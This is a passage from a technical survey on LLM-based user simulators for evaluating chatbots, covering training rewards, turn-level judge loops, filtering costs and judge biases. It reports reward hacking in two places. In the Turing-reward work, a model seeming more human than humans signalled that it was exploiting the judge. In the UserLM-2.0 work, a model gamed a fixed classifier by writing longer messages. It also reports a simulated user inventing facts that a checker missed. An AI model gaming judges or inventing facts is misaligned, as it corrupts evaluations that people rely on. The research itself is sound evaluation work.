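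### Rewarding turns that pass for human

A person could answer the same message in many ways, so training a model to reproduce the one actual reply is unnecessarily strict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a model for replies that a judge can't tell from the real person's. The judge, a large Qwen model, receives the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated reply seems to be). The reward is

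(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

Because of the cap at 5, the model gains nothing by seeming more human than the human. In early experiments, when the model did seem more human, it was a sign that it was exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way, after ordinary training on real replies. They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs containing one real and one generated reply. People chose the generated reply 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions, where 50% is what guessing would give. But ordinary training alone had already reached 49% in the chatbot conversations, so most of the success there came before the new reward was added. The test covered only single replies to real conversations, so it can't show whether the model would keep up the role, stay on topic or leave at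 a sensible point over a conversation of its own.

### Staying on task

UserLM-8b sounds human but wanders, while prompted assistants do the reverse. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* introduces UserLM-2.0, trained for both goals at once. The starting point was an assistant version of Llama 3.1, despite the earlier finding in favour of base models. After training on real user messages, the model practised whole conversations and received the reward

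quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats an earlier turn or switches roles, which makes the entire reward 0. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier classifies the user's messages as real. Termination adds 0.2 if the user leaves after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 if the user leaves too early.

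The classifier also has to keep learning. When it was fixed, the model learned within 75 training steps to exploit it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations.

A simulated conversation counted as valid if it met the quality rules, ended with the proper signal, covered at least 80% of the task and went undetected by at least one of three detectors.

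| User | Average coverage | Fooled a detector | Valid | Cost of 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | $0.16 |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% | $2.14 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% | – |

Fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. The strictest of the three, trained specifically to recognise the simulator under test, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of being real of only 9.4%, down from 25.3% before the reward training. The training made the model better at its task and harder for a general-purpose detector to distinguish from real users, but it also introduced patterns that a specialised detector could learn. Complex tasks also remain difficult, and only 12.6%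 of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid when it had seven details to convey.

When the researchers also tried a language model as the judge of naturalness, fewer conversations fooled a detector. The share was 14.0% or 24.5%, depending on the judge's instructions, compared with 42.0% without the naturalness reward. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose language-model judge improved the replies. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues measured success with people and another language model, while a trained classifier can pick up regularities in length and pace that both overlook.

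### Users who open up or withdraw

None of these methods specifies how the user should respond to good or bad treatment. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots for emotional support, makes this its central rule. Each simulated user has a hidden list of things to reveal, sorted into surface, middle and core layers, and the chatbot has to earn access to the deeper ones.

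In their example, a woman says that she is getting married next year and is terrified of it. If the chatbot says it is there for her, she replies that it has been on her mind for months, and reveals nothing new. If it recognises that marriage feels to her like giving up her own say, she admits that she fears losing control of her life. If it calls her fear normal, predicts that the couple will be very happy and suggests talking to her fiancé, she answers only "mm." This third reply sounds the warmest, but she can't bear being told that marriage is fine.

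Liu, He and colleagues later published the full rules in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026). The user's trust ranges from level 0 to level 4. Levels 0 and 1 allow the user to reveal only surface facts, levels 2 and 3 allow feelings, and level 4 allows the deepest fears. Each chatbot reply changes the level as follows.

| The chatbot's reply | Effect on trust |
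|---|---|
| Makes the user feel heard | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Makes the user feel safe | Rises to 3, but only from 2 |
| Earns deep trust | Rises to 4, but only from 3 |
| Continues the support, or rushes to advice | No change |
| Is bland | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Judges, lectures or touches a sore point | Falls by one level |

By these rules, the bride's admission seems to come too early, since it belongs to the core layer and one understanding reply earns only level 2. Liu and colleagues also point out the odd result that, at level 4, the chatbot loses one level for a lecture and three for a bland remark. But the lecture also makes the user guarded about the subject that was coming up.

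A separate program applies the rules only while generating training conversations. In the test, the trained user model has to follow them by itself. To check whether it does, Liu and colleagues had each simulated user talk to a considerate chatbot and to one that deliberately touched sore points. They gave 1 if the user went beyond surface facts only with the considerate chatbot, −1 if it did so only with the other, and 0 if there was no difference. In Chinese, a model trained only on real conversations averaged 0.08, and one trained only on synthetic conversations averaged 0.61. The real conversations helped little because raters had approved of the chatbot in only 2.28% of them, which left few examples of a person opening up to a good chatbot.

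Real people only partly follow the rules. In 999 real sessions, deeper disclosures tended to come after the chatbot had earned them, but the chatbot's progress through the levels didn't reliably predict how much a person eventually revealed. Liu and colleagues note that people can be less inhibited with a machine, so their simulated users may be too guarded. The simulated users may also be too terse, as 53.5% of their messages have eight Chinese characters or fewer, compared with 27.1% of real people's.

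In MEDAL, by contrast, the user's affective state is fixed, so the book editor's prompt calls her sad whether the chatbot has comforted or ignored her. The user model can react to the chatbot's replies, but it has no rule for doing so, and its assistant habits make it likely to thank the chatbot either way. A fixed mood is enough to test whether a chatbot notices sadness, but testing whether it deals with sadness well requires a user whose behaviour depends on how she is treated. That means writing a detailed list of secrets and sore points for every user, which would be excessive for a conversation about a wet keyboard.

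### Prompted or trained

A prompted model needs no training data and can take on a new persona, scene or language within minutes. MEDAL required six languages, whereas UserLM-8b was trained only on English conversations. Prompted models also follow complicated instructions better than most trained ones. They may be good enough for ranking chatbots. When Liu and colleagues replaced their trained user simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1, none of the 12 chatbots moved more than two places in the ranking. But every chatbot's score rose, by 0.521 points on average, so scores from the two simulators aren't comparable. This comparison between simulators doesn't show which scores real users would have given.

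A trained model is the better choice when the test depends on how people write, for instance whether a chatbot can handle terse requests, details that arrive late or a user who simply leaves. It is usually small and cheap to run. But it imitates the people in its training data, who may differ from a developer's own customers, and it may repeat private information from those people's messages. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM-8b may produce more toxic language than an assistant would, since its base model probably lacked the usual safety training. UserLM-2.0 was trained with only one chatbot, so its behaviour with very different ones is uncertain. More than half of its conversations were invalid, so even this model's messages need checking.

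## Having a judge model reject unnatural turns

A bad user message is hard to remove once the chatbot has answered it, because everything that follows builds on it. MEDAL therefore checks each user turn before the target chatbot sees it:

1. The user model drafts a message from the seed context and the conversation so far.
2. The user judge reads the conversation, with the draft as its last message, and answers "Yes" or "No". A "No" comes with a brief reason.
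3. After a "Yes", the draft joins the conversation and the chatbot replies. If the draft contains the end signal, the conversation stops.
4. After a "No", the user model writes a new draft from a prompt that now includes the rejected draft and the judge's reason. The judge checks the new draft as in step 2.
5. The user model gets up to 10 attempts at the opening message and up to 5 at each later one. If all 5 fail, the conversation ends there.

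Every opening passed within its 10 attempts, so MEDAL lost no seed at this stage. The prompt holds only one rejected draft at a time. On the third attempt, it includes the second draft and what was wrong with it but no longer includes the first, so the user model could repeat its original mistake.

### The judge's criteria

The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, runs at a temperature of 0.1, so it should nearly always give the same verdict on the same draft. Mendonça and colleagues limit its answer to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) to keep the feedback short. The limit would simply cut off a longer explanation, so they also request a brief one in the prompt. A draft has to meet all six criteria.

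| Criterion | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Natural | Sounds like a real person in an ordinary online conversation |
| Concise and coherent | One or two sentences that fit what came before |
| Tone | The style, language and mood expected of a user, with no advice or guidance |
| Role | No offers of support, no probing follow-up questions, no admission of being an AI |
| Not repetitive | No repeated content, sentence structures or acknowledgements |
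| Ending | The end signal appears only at a natural conclusion |

In the coffee conversation, the developer could ask how long the keys need to dry, but the judge should reject a draft in which the developer tells the chatbot to let them dry overnight, because the tone and role are wrong for a user.

Real people would break some of these rules, because they correct chatbots, ask probing questions and repeat themselves when they don't get an answer. MEDAL's book editor asked for recent data on religious trends, and the chatbot asked whether she had seen any numbers herself. A human annotator later complained that it hadn't answered her question. Many people would have asked again, but the judge's instructions treat repeated content as a fault. The editor instead said she was curious about the reasons for the trend. MEDAL prints only accepted messages, so readers can't tell whether she repeated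 her question in a rejected draft.

The judge doesn't apply the rule consistently either. In both his second and his last message, the developer accepts the chatbot's advice and hopes that the keyboard will survive, yet the judge let both through.

### What the judge doesn't know

Mendonça and colleagues describe the judge as checking whether a message suits the scene, the persona and the language. But the only input in the judge's printed prompt is the conversation. Unless the code adds the seed context, the judge has no description of the user to check messages against. It could detect if the developer contradicted himself, but not if he claimed ten years' experience of Java, which his persona rules out. It would also have no basis for rejecting the editor's messages because they hardly sound sad. It couldn't detect that an opening message is in the wrong language either, because there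 is no earlier message to compare it with.

The prompt omits two other tasks that Mendonça and colleagues assign to the judge. They write that the judge decides whether the conversation should end, but the prompt only lets it approve or reject an end signal from the user model. They also rely on the judge to refuse some harmful messages, since some Atomic10x scenes allude to self-harm or hurting others. None of the six criteria mentions harm, so any such refusal would depend on Gemini's own safety training.

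A judge that knows the user's situation can check much more. In *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users who have a task to complete, one rubric gives the judge the user's scenario. The simulated user fails if it invents an order number, mixes up the details of two items, or says "yes" when the chatbot suggests an email address that isn't in the scenario. It should correct the chatbot or admit that it doesn't know. A false answer fails even if it follows a mistake by the chatbot.

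This rubric wouldn't work unchanged in MEDAL, because the scenes are so vague that the user model has to invent details like the coffee. A judge could still reject inventions that contradict the persona. Checking the mood would be riskier, because a judge that requires sadness in every message may push the user model towards the overacting that Zhu and colleagues found in customer-service simulations.

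### The cost of repeated attempts

Each attempt takes two calls to a language model, one for the draft and one for the verdict. Mendonça and colleagues report an average success rate of over 90% with five attempts. They also estimate that the loop quadruples the cost of the process, assuming that drafts and verdicts cost the same. If that estimate refers to the cost of a user turn, the average turn took two attempts.

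These figures can be compared with a simple model in which every attempt has the same chance p of passing, whatever happened before. All five attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)⁵. For a success rate of 90%,

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.1, so p ≈ 0.37.

The average number of attempts, with a limit of five, is

(1 − (1 − p)⁵) / p = 0.9 / 0.37 ≈ 2.4,

which comes to about 4.9 calls per turn, somewhat more than the reported four. The difference may only reflect the vagueness of "over 90%", because a success rate of 96% would give almost exactly four calls.

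But attempts are unlikely to be independent, because some turns are harder than others. If the chatbot has just wished the user good luck for the third time, almost any reply will sound repetitive, and a consistent judge will keep rejecting the replies. Suppose that 10% of turns never pass and the others pass 60% of the time on each attempt. About 89% of turns then pass within five attempts, at an average of 4.0 calls. Both numbers are close to the reported figures. For a given success rate, uneven difficulty lowers the average number of calls because most turns pass quickly and the ones that never pass stop after five attempts.

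The judge's feedback also makes later attempts depend on earlier ones, but it has the opposite effect on this calculation. If the judge's reasons for rejecting a turn help, later attempts pass more often than first ones. For the same overall success rate, first attempts must then pass less often, which raises the average number of calls. MEDAL doesn't report success rates for each attempt, so we can't separate the two effects from its figures.

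MEDAL had 38,400 conversations with up to four user turns after each opening, so it had to generate up to 153,600 of these later turns. At four calls per turn, that is up to about 614,000 calls, not counting the chatbots' replies. The amount of computation also depends on the length of the texts. The judge's output is very short, but its input includes the whole conversation for every verdict.

### Conversations that end early

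Failed turns also affect which conversations the dataset contains. Mendonça and colleagues call the 90% a "pass-rate" for turns after the opening, but don't say whether it is the share of turns that passed or the share of conversations without a failure. The average conversation length helps indicate which they mean.

Suppose that 10% of later user turns failed and ended the conversation. Every conversation would contain the opening and the chatbot's reply, 90% would contain a second pair of messages, 81% a third, and so on up to the limit of ten messages. The average length would be

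2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 8.2 messages.

Natural endings would make the conversations even shorter. But MEDAL's conversations average 9.12 messages, which corresponds to only about 4.6% of later user turns ending the conversation for any reason. The final filter, which removed 6.44% of conversations, can't explain the gap, because even removing only two-message conversations would have raised the average from 8.2 to just 8.6.

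So a 10% failure rate per turn doesn't fit the finished dataset, unless the team replaced conversations that failed. Perhaps the subset used for the estimate was unusually difficult, or "over 90%" means over 95%. The figure may also mean that 90% of conversations had no failed turn. In that case, about 2.6% of turns would have failed, and the average length would be 9.5 messages before natural endings shortened it. We can't tell from the average which explanation is right, because MEDAL doesn't count failed turns and natural endings separately.

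Even a low failure rate can distort a comparison between chatbots. A confused or repetitive chatbot is harder to answer naturally, so its conversations may end sooner, before it can make further mistakes. The differences between languages are consistent with this. The chatbots did worst in German, partly because the Qwen models mixed in Chinese and English words, and German conversations were the shortest, with 8.89 messages on average. English conversations were the longest, with 9.35. By the same calculation, about 5.9% of later user turns ended the conversation in German and 3.4% in English. But Gemini may be stricter in German, or the user models may have chosen to leave more often.

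The judge also changes the mix of messages in conversations that continue. Suppose that 20% of a user model's drafts are complaints, and that the judge accepts 30% of complaints but 60% of everything else. If the user model keeps trying without feedback until a draft passes, the share of complaints among accepted messages is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 11%.

The judge has removed nearly half the complaints, although it has no rule against complaining. Feedback could increase the loss, since a user model whose complaint was just rejected may write something more agreeable. MEDAL's human annotators rated only accepted messages, so their ratings can't show what the judge removed.

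### A second filter after the conversation

A GPT-4.1 filter for wrong language and role reversal removed 2,473 finished conversations. The user judge already had instructions to reject role reversal, so either it missed the role-reversal cases or GPT-4.1 flagged them by mistake.

The English results help separate the two faults. MEDAL generated 6,400 conversations in each language, and about 6,000 English ones remained after filtering, a loss of roughly 6%. User models rarely switch languages when both the instructions and the conversation are in English, so most of the English losses were probably role reversals or conversations that GPT-4.1 mistook for them. The other languages lost between about 5% and 8%, so the losses were not concentrated in a single language.

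Even a careful judge could let through enough bad turns to spoil 6.44% of conversations. Conversations average between four and five user turns, so if faults occurred independently, one missed bad turn in about every 70 turns would spoil that many. In practice, a simulated user that has started giving advice will probably continue, so there may be even fewer separate lapses.

GPT-4.1 was given the whole conversation, where a gradual change of role is easier to detect. It may also be a more accurate judge than Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Mendonça and colleagues tested language models as chatbot evaluators, GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.45, compared with 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That was a different task, though, and they report no human check of the conversations that GPT-4.1 removed. The number removed also doesn't measure the benefit of the loop, because it reflects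 only the faults that remained after the judge had prevented others.

### Running the whole conversation again

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Query Execution*, check both individual turns and finished conversations. They test AI agents that search a hospital database for a user. In one task, the user wants the number of patients with a family history of breast cancer, counting only admissions from the last 90 days. The simulated user has to begin with a vague question and supply the details gradually. If it never mentions the 90 days, the agent will probably return the wrong number, and the benchmark would record the user's omission as the agent's error.

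Their check of each turn resembles MEDAL's, except that the verifier also receives the user's instructions. If it rejects a message, a separate call to a language model explains the fault and writes a revised version, which goes back to the verifier. After the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the full transcript, the instructions and the correct database query. If it finds that the user broke a rule, the entire conversation runs again, with an explanation of the mistake added to the prompts for checking and revising messages.

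Lee and colleagues list the errors that caused these repeats, all of which had got past the check of individual turns.

| User's error | Share of repeats |
|---|---|
| Left out a condition | 41.8% |
| Ended the conversation too early | 19.5% |
| Did something not in the instructions | 15.6% |
| Broke a rule of style, such as revealing every goal at once | 15.4% |
| Other | 7.7% |

The most common error, leaving out information, is very hard to detect from a single message. A user who hasn't mentioned the 90 days may still do so in the next turn, so a judge can confirm the omission only when the conversation ends. Lee and colleagues also found that correcting one error could introduce another, because the models struggled to satisfy many rules at once.

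A manual inspection of 100 conversations found that the final check wrongly rejected valid behaviour in 10% and missed an error in 9%, though none of the missed errors was serious enough to invalidate the task. Wrong rejections happened mainly because the checker had the correct query and the user didn't. For example, a user might naturally ask about "hypertension" and be rejected because the query requires specific diagnostic codes.

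Lee and colleagues consider wrong rejections harmless because they only lead to another run. They repeat a rejected conversation whether the agent succeeded or failed, which avoids the bias of giving the agent a second chance only after a failure. But the repeats could still make the test easier. If the checker tends to reject natural, imprecise wording, the remaining conversations will contain more users whose wording happens to match the database's. The checker's explanations could also give the simulated user hints about the correct query in the next run, even though the user never sees the query.

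*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) also has a judge assess the user's side of a whole conversation. The user must sound natural, be consistent, allow the task to progress, avoid excessive repetition and genuinely pursue the goal. The judge sees the chatbot's messages to help it decide whether the user's responses were reasonable. This would be fairer to the book editor than MEDAL's rule, because repeating a question once after an evasive answer isn't excessive. But a conversation has to pass all five tests. If each test wrongly failed 3% of good conversations, and these errors were independent, the judge would reject 14% of good conversations.

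### Choosing the best of many conversations

Another possibility is to generate many complete conversations and keep the one that best fits the intended user. *Controllable User Simulation* tried this with a user model trained on WildChat. For each persona, the model produced up to 512 conversations, and a language model selected the best match.

| Method | Calls per conversation | Match with persona (0 to 1) |
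|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 conversations | 57 | 0.09 |
| Best of 256 conversations | 909 | 0.25 |
| Best of 512 conversations | 1,818 | 0.34 |
| Model trained to follow persona descriptions | 6 | 0.77 |

Selecting the best of 64 candidates at every turn did worse, with a match of 0.13 for 574 calls. Choosing among whole conversations probably takes more calls than the 1,818 listed in the table. That figure is 512 times the model's average of 3.55 turns, so it seems to leave out the chatbot's replies and the judge's verdicts.

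These results are so poor largely because the model generating the candidates wasn't given the persona and could only match it by chance. If one conversation in a thousand fits a particular persona, 512 attempts have only a 40% chance of including one. The experiment therefore shows that selection is a bad substitute for instructions, but not that selection would fail with a user model that has been given its role. MEDAL's user model relies less on chance because it is given the seed context and told why its last draft failed.

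### Which check to use

Whether to check every turn or repeat whole conversations depends partly on how often the user model makes mistakes. Suppose a conversation has five user turns and five chatbot replies, and we count every call equally. Assume also that mistakes are independent, the checks are always right and attempts are unlimited. Checking each turn requires a verdict on every draft, while checking whole conversations requires only one verdict per conversation but means starting again after any mistake.

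| Drafts with a fault | Calls when checking each turn | Calls when repeating whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 13 |
| 15% | 17 | 25 |
| 40% | 22 | 141 |

Repeating whole conversations takes less compute than having a judge reject individual turns when fewer than about 7% of drafts are faulty. Above that, the compute needed rises quickly because five good turns in a row become unlikely.

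The choice of check also depends on the kind of fault. Checking each turn suits casual conversation like MEDAL's, where one role reversal can derail everything after it and there are no required facts to cover. A task with required details, as in the hospital benchmark, also needs a check at the end, and the checker must be given those details. Choosing the best of several conversations makes sense for collecting a few clear examples of a rare type of user, if the user model has instructions to play that type. It is a poor way to estimate a chatbot's average score, because the judge picks the most typical example of each persona and discards the ordinary variation among real people.

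With any of these methods, a tester should keep the rejected drafts and conversations, along with the reasons for rejecting them. If many contain complaints or repeated questions that the chatbot failed to answer, the judge is removing some of the hardest users from the test.

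## Whether the checking step improves the turns

MEDAL's loop of checking and redrafting takes a lot of computation, but Mendonça and colleagues don't compare its results with those of a run without it. Their annotators saw only accepted messages, so the rejected drafts may have been no worse than the messages that replaced them. Each time the judge rejects a draft and accepts a later one, the user model has written two messages for the same point in the same conversation. Annotators could compare the two without knowing the judge's verdicts and pick the one a real user is more likely to have sent.

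### Comparing drafts with rewrites

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind. It tests AI agents that answer requests by calling online services, such as a sports database. In one task, the simulated user asks when the big game is, but doesn't say he means the Lakers in October until the agent asks. Once he has an answer, he makes two more requests.

In their checking step, which differs from MEDAL's, a checker looks for eleven kinds of fault, including repetition, invented facts, ignoring what the agent said, and *templating* (reusing the sentence frame of an earlier message with only the key term changed). If it finds a fault, a fixer rewrites the message, which then enters the conversation without a second check. A single Qwen model with 32 billion parameters writes, checks and rewrites the messages.

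Gholami and colleagues took 1,272 user turns from 322 conversations that they had generated without checking. They ran the checker on every turn and the fixer on every flagged one. They kept the preceding conversation fixed and generated nothing after the turn, so each draft and its rewrite differ only in the message. The checker flagged 543 turns (43%), and the fixer changed 536 of them.

A program then counted defects in both versions, using fixed rules for repeated sentence frames, copied messages, and messages that were empty or didn't advance the conversation. It found 335 defects in the drafts and 197 in the rewrites, a drop of 41%. The rewrite had fewer defects in 167 cases, more in 37 and the same number in 332. This count favours the fixer, because the checker's instructions were to remove much the same faults as the program counted.

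Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, so they also had people compare 120 randomly chosen rewritten turns with the original drafts. The annotators saw each pair in random order, weren't told which version was which, and had to pick one. They chose the rewrite in 76 pairs, or 63% (95% confidence interval 54% to 72%). The result depended heavily on which faults the checker had found. A turn can appear in several rows of the table because the checker often reported more than one fault.

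| Fault the checker reported | Rewrite preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored context | 26 of 34 | 76% |
| Repetition | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| Lack of progress | 34 of 45 | 76% |
| Templating and nothing else | 27 of 47 | 57% |
| Verbosity | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The result for turns flagged only for templating is indistinguishable from chance. These made up 40% of flagged turns, so about 216 of the 543 were rewritten with no clear benefit. Gholami and colleagues think a checker that ignored surface phrasing would keep most of the improvement at a lower cost, but they haven't tested one. When the checker flagged verbosity, the fixer seems to have cut content that the annotators valued. Nineteen pairs are too few to be sure of this, but the same problem could affect MEDAL, whose judge also enforces brevity.

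The annotators were instructed to choose the better message, not the more human one, using five criteria in a fixed order: whether it was grounded in what the agent had provided, took account of the context, advanced the task, avoided templated phrasing and, finally, sounded natural. By this standard, a simulated user who ignores the agent's answer and asks again is worse than one who doesn't, even if many real users would ask again.

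This distinction matters because the annotators tended to choose messages that opened by acknowledging the agent's last message. The rewrites did this in 43% of pairs, and the drafts in 20%. In the 46 pairs where only one version did it, the annotators chose that version 41 times. In the other 74 pairs, they preferred the rewrite only 57% of the time, which could be chance. Gholami and colleagues count the acknowledgement as part of the repair, since it is an obvious way to fix a message that ignored the agent. This is plausible, because the checker had reported ignored context in half of the 46 pairs and in only 15% of the rest. But it also means that much of the improvement came from making the simulated user more attentive. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users are already too cooperative compared with real people doing the same customer-service tasks.

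The experiment also has no control in which the fixer rewrites turns that the checker had passed. Without one, we can't tell how much the checker helped by finding the right turns and how much annotators preferred rewritten messages in general. However, the chance-level result for templating suggests that rewriting alone doesn't make annotators prefer a message.

The improvement was larger in a study of faults that are easier to define. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) simulates users who ask a coding agent to fix software but can't run code. The user model checks its own replies and revises any that break the rules, for instance by claiming to have run a test. Annotators judged whether each turn was faithful to the problem, pursued the user's goal and respected the user's limits. The revision step raised the share of turns that met all three criteria from 84.1% to 99.1%, and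 the share of conversations with no faults from 82.5% to 97.5%. The criteria don't measure whether a message sounds human, so the study supports checking for false claims but not for style.

The checker can miss false claims if the rules don't cover them. In one of Gholami and colleagues' conversations, the agent fails to find the date of the Lakers' first home game. The simulated user says he has checked the team's website himself and supplies a date and an opponent, neither of which appears earlier in the conversation. His instructions prohibited him from attributing invented facts to the agent, but not from inventing facts himself. The checker let the message through, and his remaining requests were about the invented game.

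### The score for whole conversations

Gholami and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the user's side of whole conversations on seven aspects, including realism, awareness of context and progress towards the goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted average was 0.862 without the checking step and 0.871 with it.

They don't treat this rise as evidence that checking works, and they give good reasons why an effect on individual turns would barely show in such a score. The average conversation had about four user turns, and the fixer changed fewer than two of them. By the program's count, the rewrites removed 138 defects from 322 conversations, or fewer than one for every two. The two averages also come from separately generated conversations, so chance differences could hide a small effect or look like one.

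Better turns may also not add up to better conversations. The experiment on individual turns can't settle this because it doesn't show how the agent would have replied to the rewritten message. The small differences between aspects fit the annotators' choices. Awareness of context rose by 0.011 and conversational flow by 0.012, but natural language by only 0.003.

### Simulated users who outscore people

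Gholami and colleagues then gave the same judge human-written conversations from API-Bank, a collection of dialogues for testing how well language models use software tools. They generated a simulated conversation for each of API-Bank's 622 opening requests. The table leaves out 54 human-written dialogues that consisted of a single line.

| Aspect | Simulated users (Qwen, with checking) | Human-written dialogues |
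|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| Realism | 0.766 | 0.610 |
| Relevance | 0.885 | 0.677 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.850 | 0.715 |
| Awareness of context | 0.888 | 0.909 |
| Clarity | 0.903 | 0.916 |

This judge rated the simulated users as much more realistic than the human-written ones, but Gholami and colleagues don't believe that they were. They attribute part of the gap to length, because the simulated conversations usually had more follow-up questions and the scoring instructions reward sustained progress. Simulated and human-written users scored about the same on context awareness and clarity, which the researchers consider least affected by length. They also suspect that the judge wrongly scored the simulated users' wordy cooperation as fluency.

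The comparison has other confounds. The simulated users talked to a different agent with different tools, which may have given them more to respond to. The API-Bank dialogues are not recordings of people with real problems, and they often read like benchmark snippets, with terse wording and oddly formatted details, so the judge's rating of them as unrealistic may have been partly correct. A judge's bias towards its own model can't explain the gap, since GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower as a user (0.845) than Qwen.

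The judge also failed to penalise vagueness. On the original 322 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's messages contained 0.98 concrete references on average, such as names or identifiers, and Qwen's contained 1.98, although the messages were about equally long. About 43% of GPT-4o-mini's messages had no concrete reference, compared with 19% of Qwen's. Yet without checking, their overall scores were nearly identical, at 0.858 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.862 for Qwen. A simulated user who never names a team can't name the wrong one, so a judge that looks for mistakes finds few. The same could happen in a loop like MEDAL's, because after a rejection a vague draft is the least likely to be rejected again.

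### When model judges agree with people

Other judges have done much better, though often on easier questions. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini compare simulated conversations with a real one and score each simulation from 1 to 10 for how faithfully it reproduced the real user's behaviour. To test the judge, they took 100 real conversations with two simulations of each and chose the more faithful simulation themselves, without seeing the scores.

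| Difference between the judge's two scores | Judge agreed with the researchers |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 33 of 41 (80.5%) |
| 2 points | 17 of 20 (85.0%) |
| 3 points or more | 38 of 39 (97.4%) |

A user judge in a loop would probably achieve lower agreement than the overall 88%. Mehri and colleagues left out pairs that the judge scored equally, which are likely to be the hardest. Their judge also had the real conversation for comparison, whereas MEDAL's has only the draft and what came before it. A judge that accepts or rejects single messages also has to decide many borderline cases.

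Smaller judges can be much weaker. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tested a Qwen judge with 9 billion parameters, trying ten sets of examples in its prompt. With the best set, the judge picked out the real conversation 71% of the time. When it gave scores from 1 to 5, using another set, it was off by 1.2 points on average.

Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorBench*, test more directly whether a judge can recognise real users. They took 795 conversations with real people from four public collections and had a language model describe what each person wanted and how they behaved. User models then played these people. The chatbot had the original conversation as a guide, so that the simulated one would follow the same course. A judge compared the results in three ways:

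- *GTEval*: the judge reads the real and the simulated conversation and rates from 0 to 1 how similar the two users are.
- *Pairwise indistinguishability*: the judge reads both without labels and chooses the user who sounds more human, or declares a tie. The simulated user's win rate is (wins + ½ × ties) / judgments, so 0.5 means that the judge favours neither side.
- *Rubric-and-Reason*: the judge reads only the simulated conversation and answers yes or no to whether the user seems real.

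Rubric-and-Reason most resembles the task of MEDAL's judge, but the win rate is more informative about a judge's preferences. The following results come from ClariQ, a collection of people's answers to questions that clarify what they are searching for. Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge. The user model received either a description of two to four sentences or only a topic of a few words.

| User model | Information about the user | Win rate against real people | Similarity to the real user (GTEval) |
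|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full description | 0.419 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | Topic only | 0.591 | 0.219 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Full description | 0.620 | 0.213 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Topic only | 0.838 | 0.189 |

With less information, the simulated users became less similar to the real ones but seemed more human to the judge. Claude's preference for its own writing could explain why Claude scored above GPT-4o, but not why both models scored higher when given less information. In a different collection, a real person wrote that Mark was faster than Mary and Mary faster than Joe, and asked "is joe faster than mark?" Given only the topic of comparing speeds, GPT-4o asked whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah was faster. This question is fluent and sounds human, but it is unrelated to what the person wanted to know.

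Changing the judge can reverse the result. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, GPT-4o simulating the user won clearly more than half of its comparisons with real people when GPT-4o or GPT-5 was the judge. With Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it won about half or fewer. For the same user model, the share of "yes" answers under Rubric-and-Reason ranged from about 79% to 98%, depending on the judge. Hathidara and colleagues suggest that judges may favour models from their own family and recommend using several judges.

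They also compared Claude's verdicts with those of human annotators and found rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 for GTEval and 0.53 to 0.67 for the win rate. These correlations are respectable, but they can't reveal a bias that applies equally to every simulated user. If a judge overrated all the simulated users by the same amount relative to real people, their ranking wouldn't change, and neither would the correlation. The calibration test, in which the judge compares two identical copies of a conversation, can also miss biases. It can reveal a preference for whichever copy comes first, but not a preference for fluent text, since both copies are equally fluent.

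Some of the measures don't involve a judge. One is the average share of distinct words in every stretch of 50 words, expressed as a distance from the real users' mean. By such measures, Claude's vocabulary was more varied than real people's in ClariQ and less varied in another collection of search questions, though the judge rated Claude among the most human in both.

A judge's preferences also depend on its instructions. Jeong and colleagues told their judge to score messages for brevity, informality and how gradually they reveal information. It preferred the synthetic message to the real one in only 12% of pairs, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.80. But it measures only style, so a short, casual message could score well even if it made no sense in the conversation.

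### What the loop may filter out

A real person wrote the message about Mark, Mary and Joe, but MEDAL's judge ought to reject it because it has three sentences and the judge allows only one or two. If the judge also favours fluent and cooperative text, it may reject blunt, confused or odd messages that break no rule.

A judge that rewards clear and helpful messages lets through the traits that make simulated users recognisable. In *TRACER* (2026), a project on simulating customers, people identified simulated users by their lack of typos, filler words and unfinished sentences. They also noticed that these users gave too much information at once and were too cooperative.

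None of these studies measured what MEDAL's judge filters out. That judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had different instructions and may be less strict than GPT-4o-mini was in Gholami and colleagues' experiment. The designers may also have good reasons to exclude some real behaviour, such as opening greetings.

### An ablation that would measure the loss

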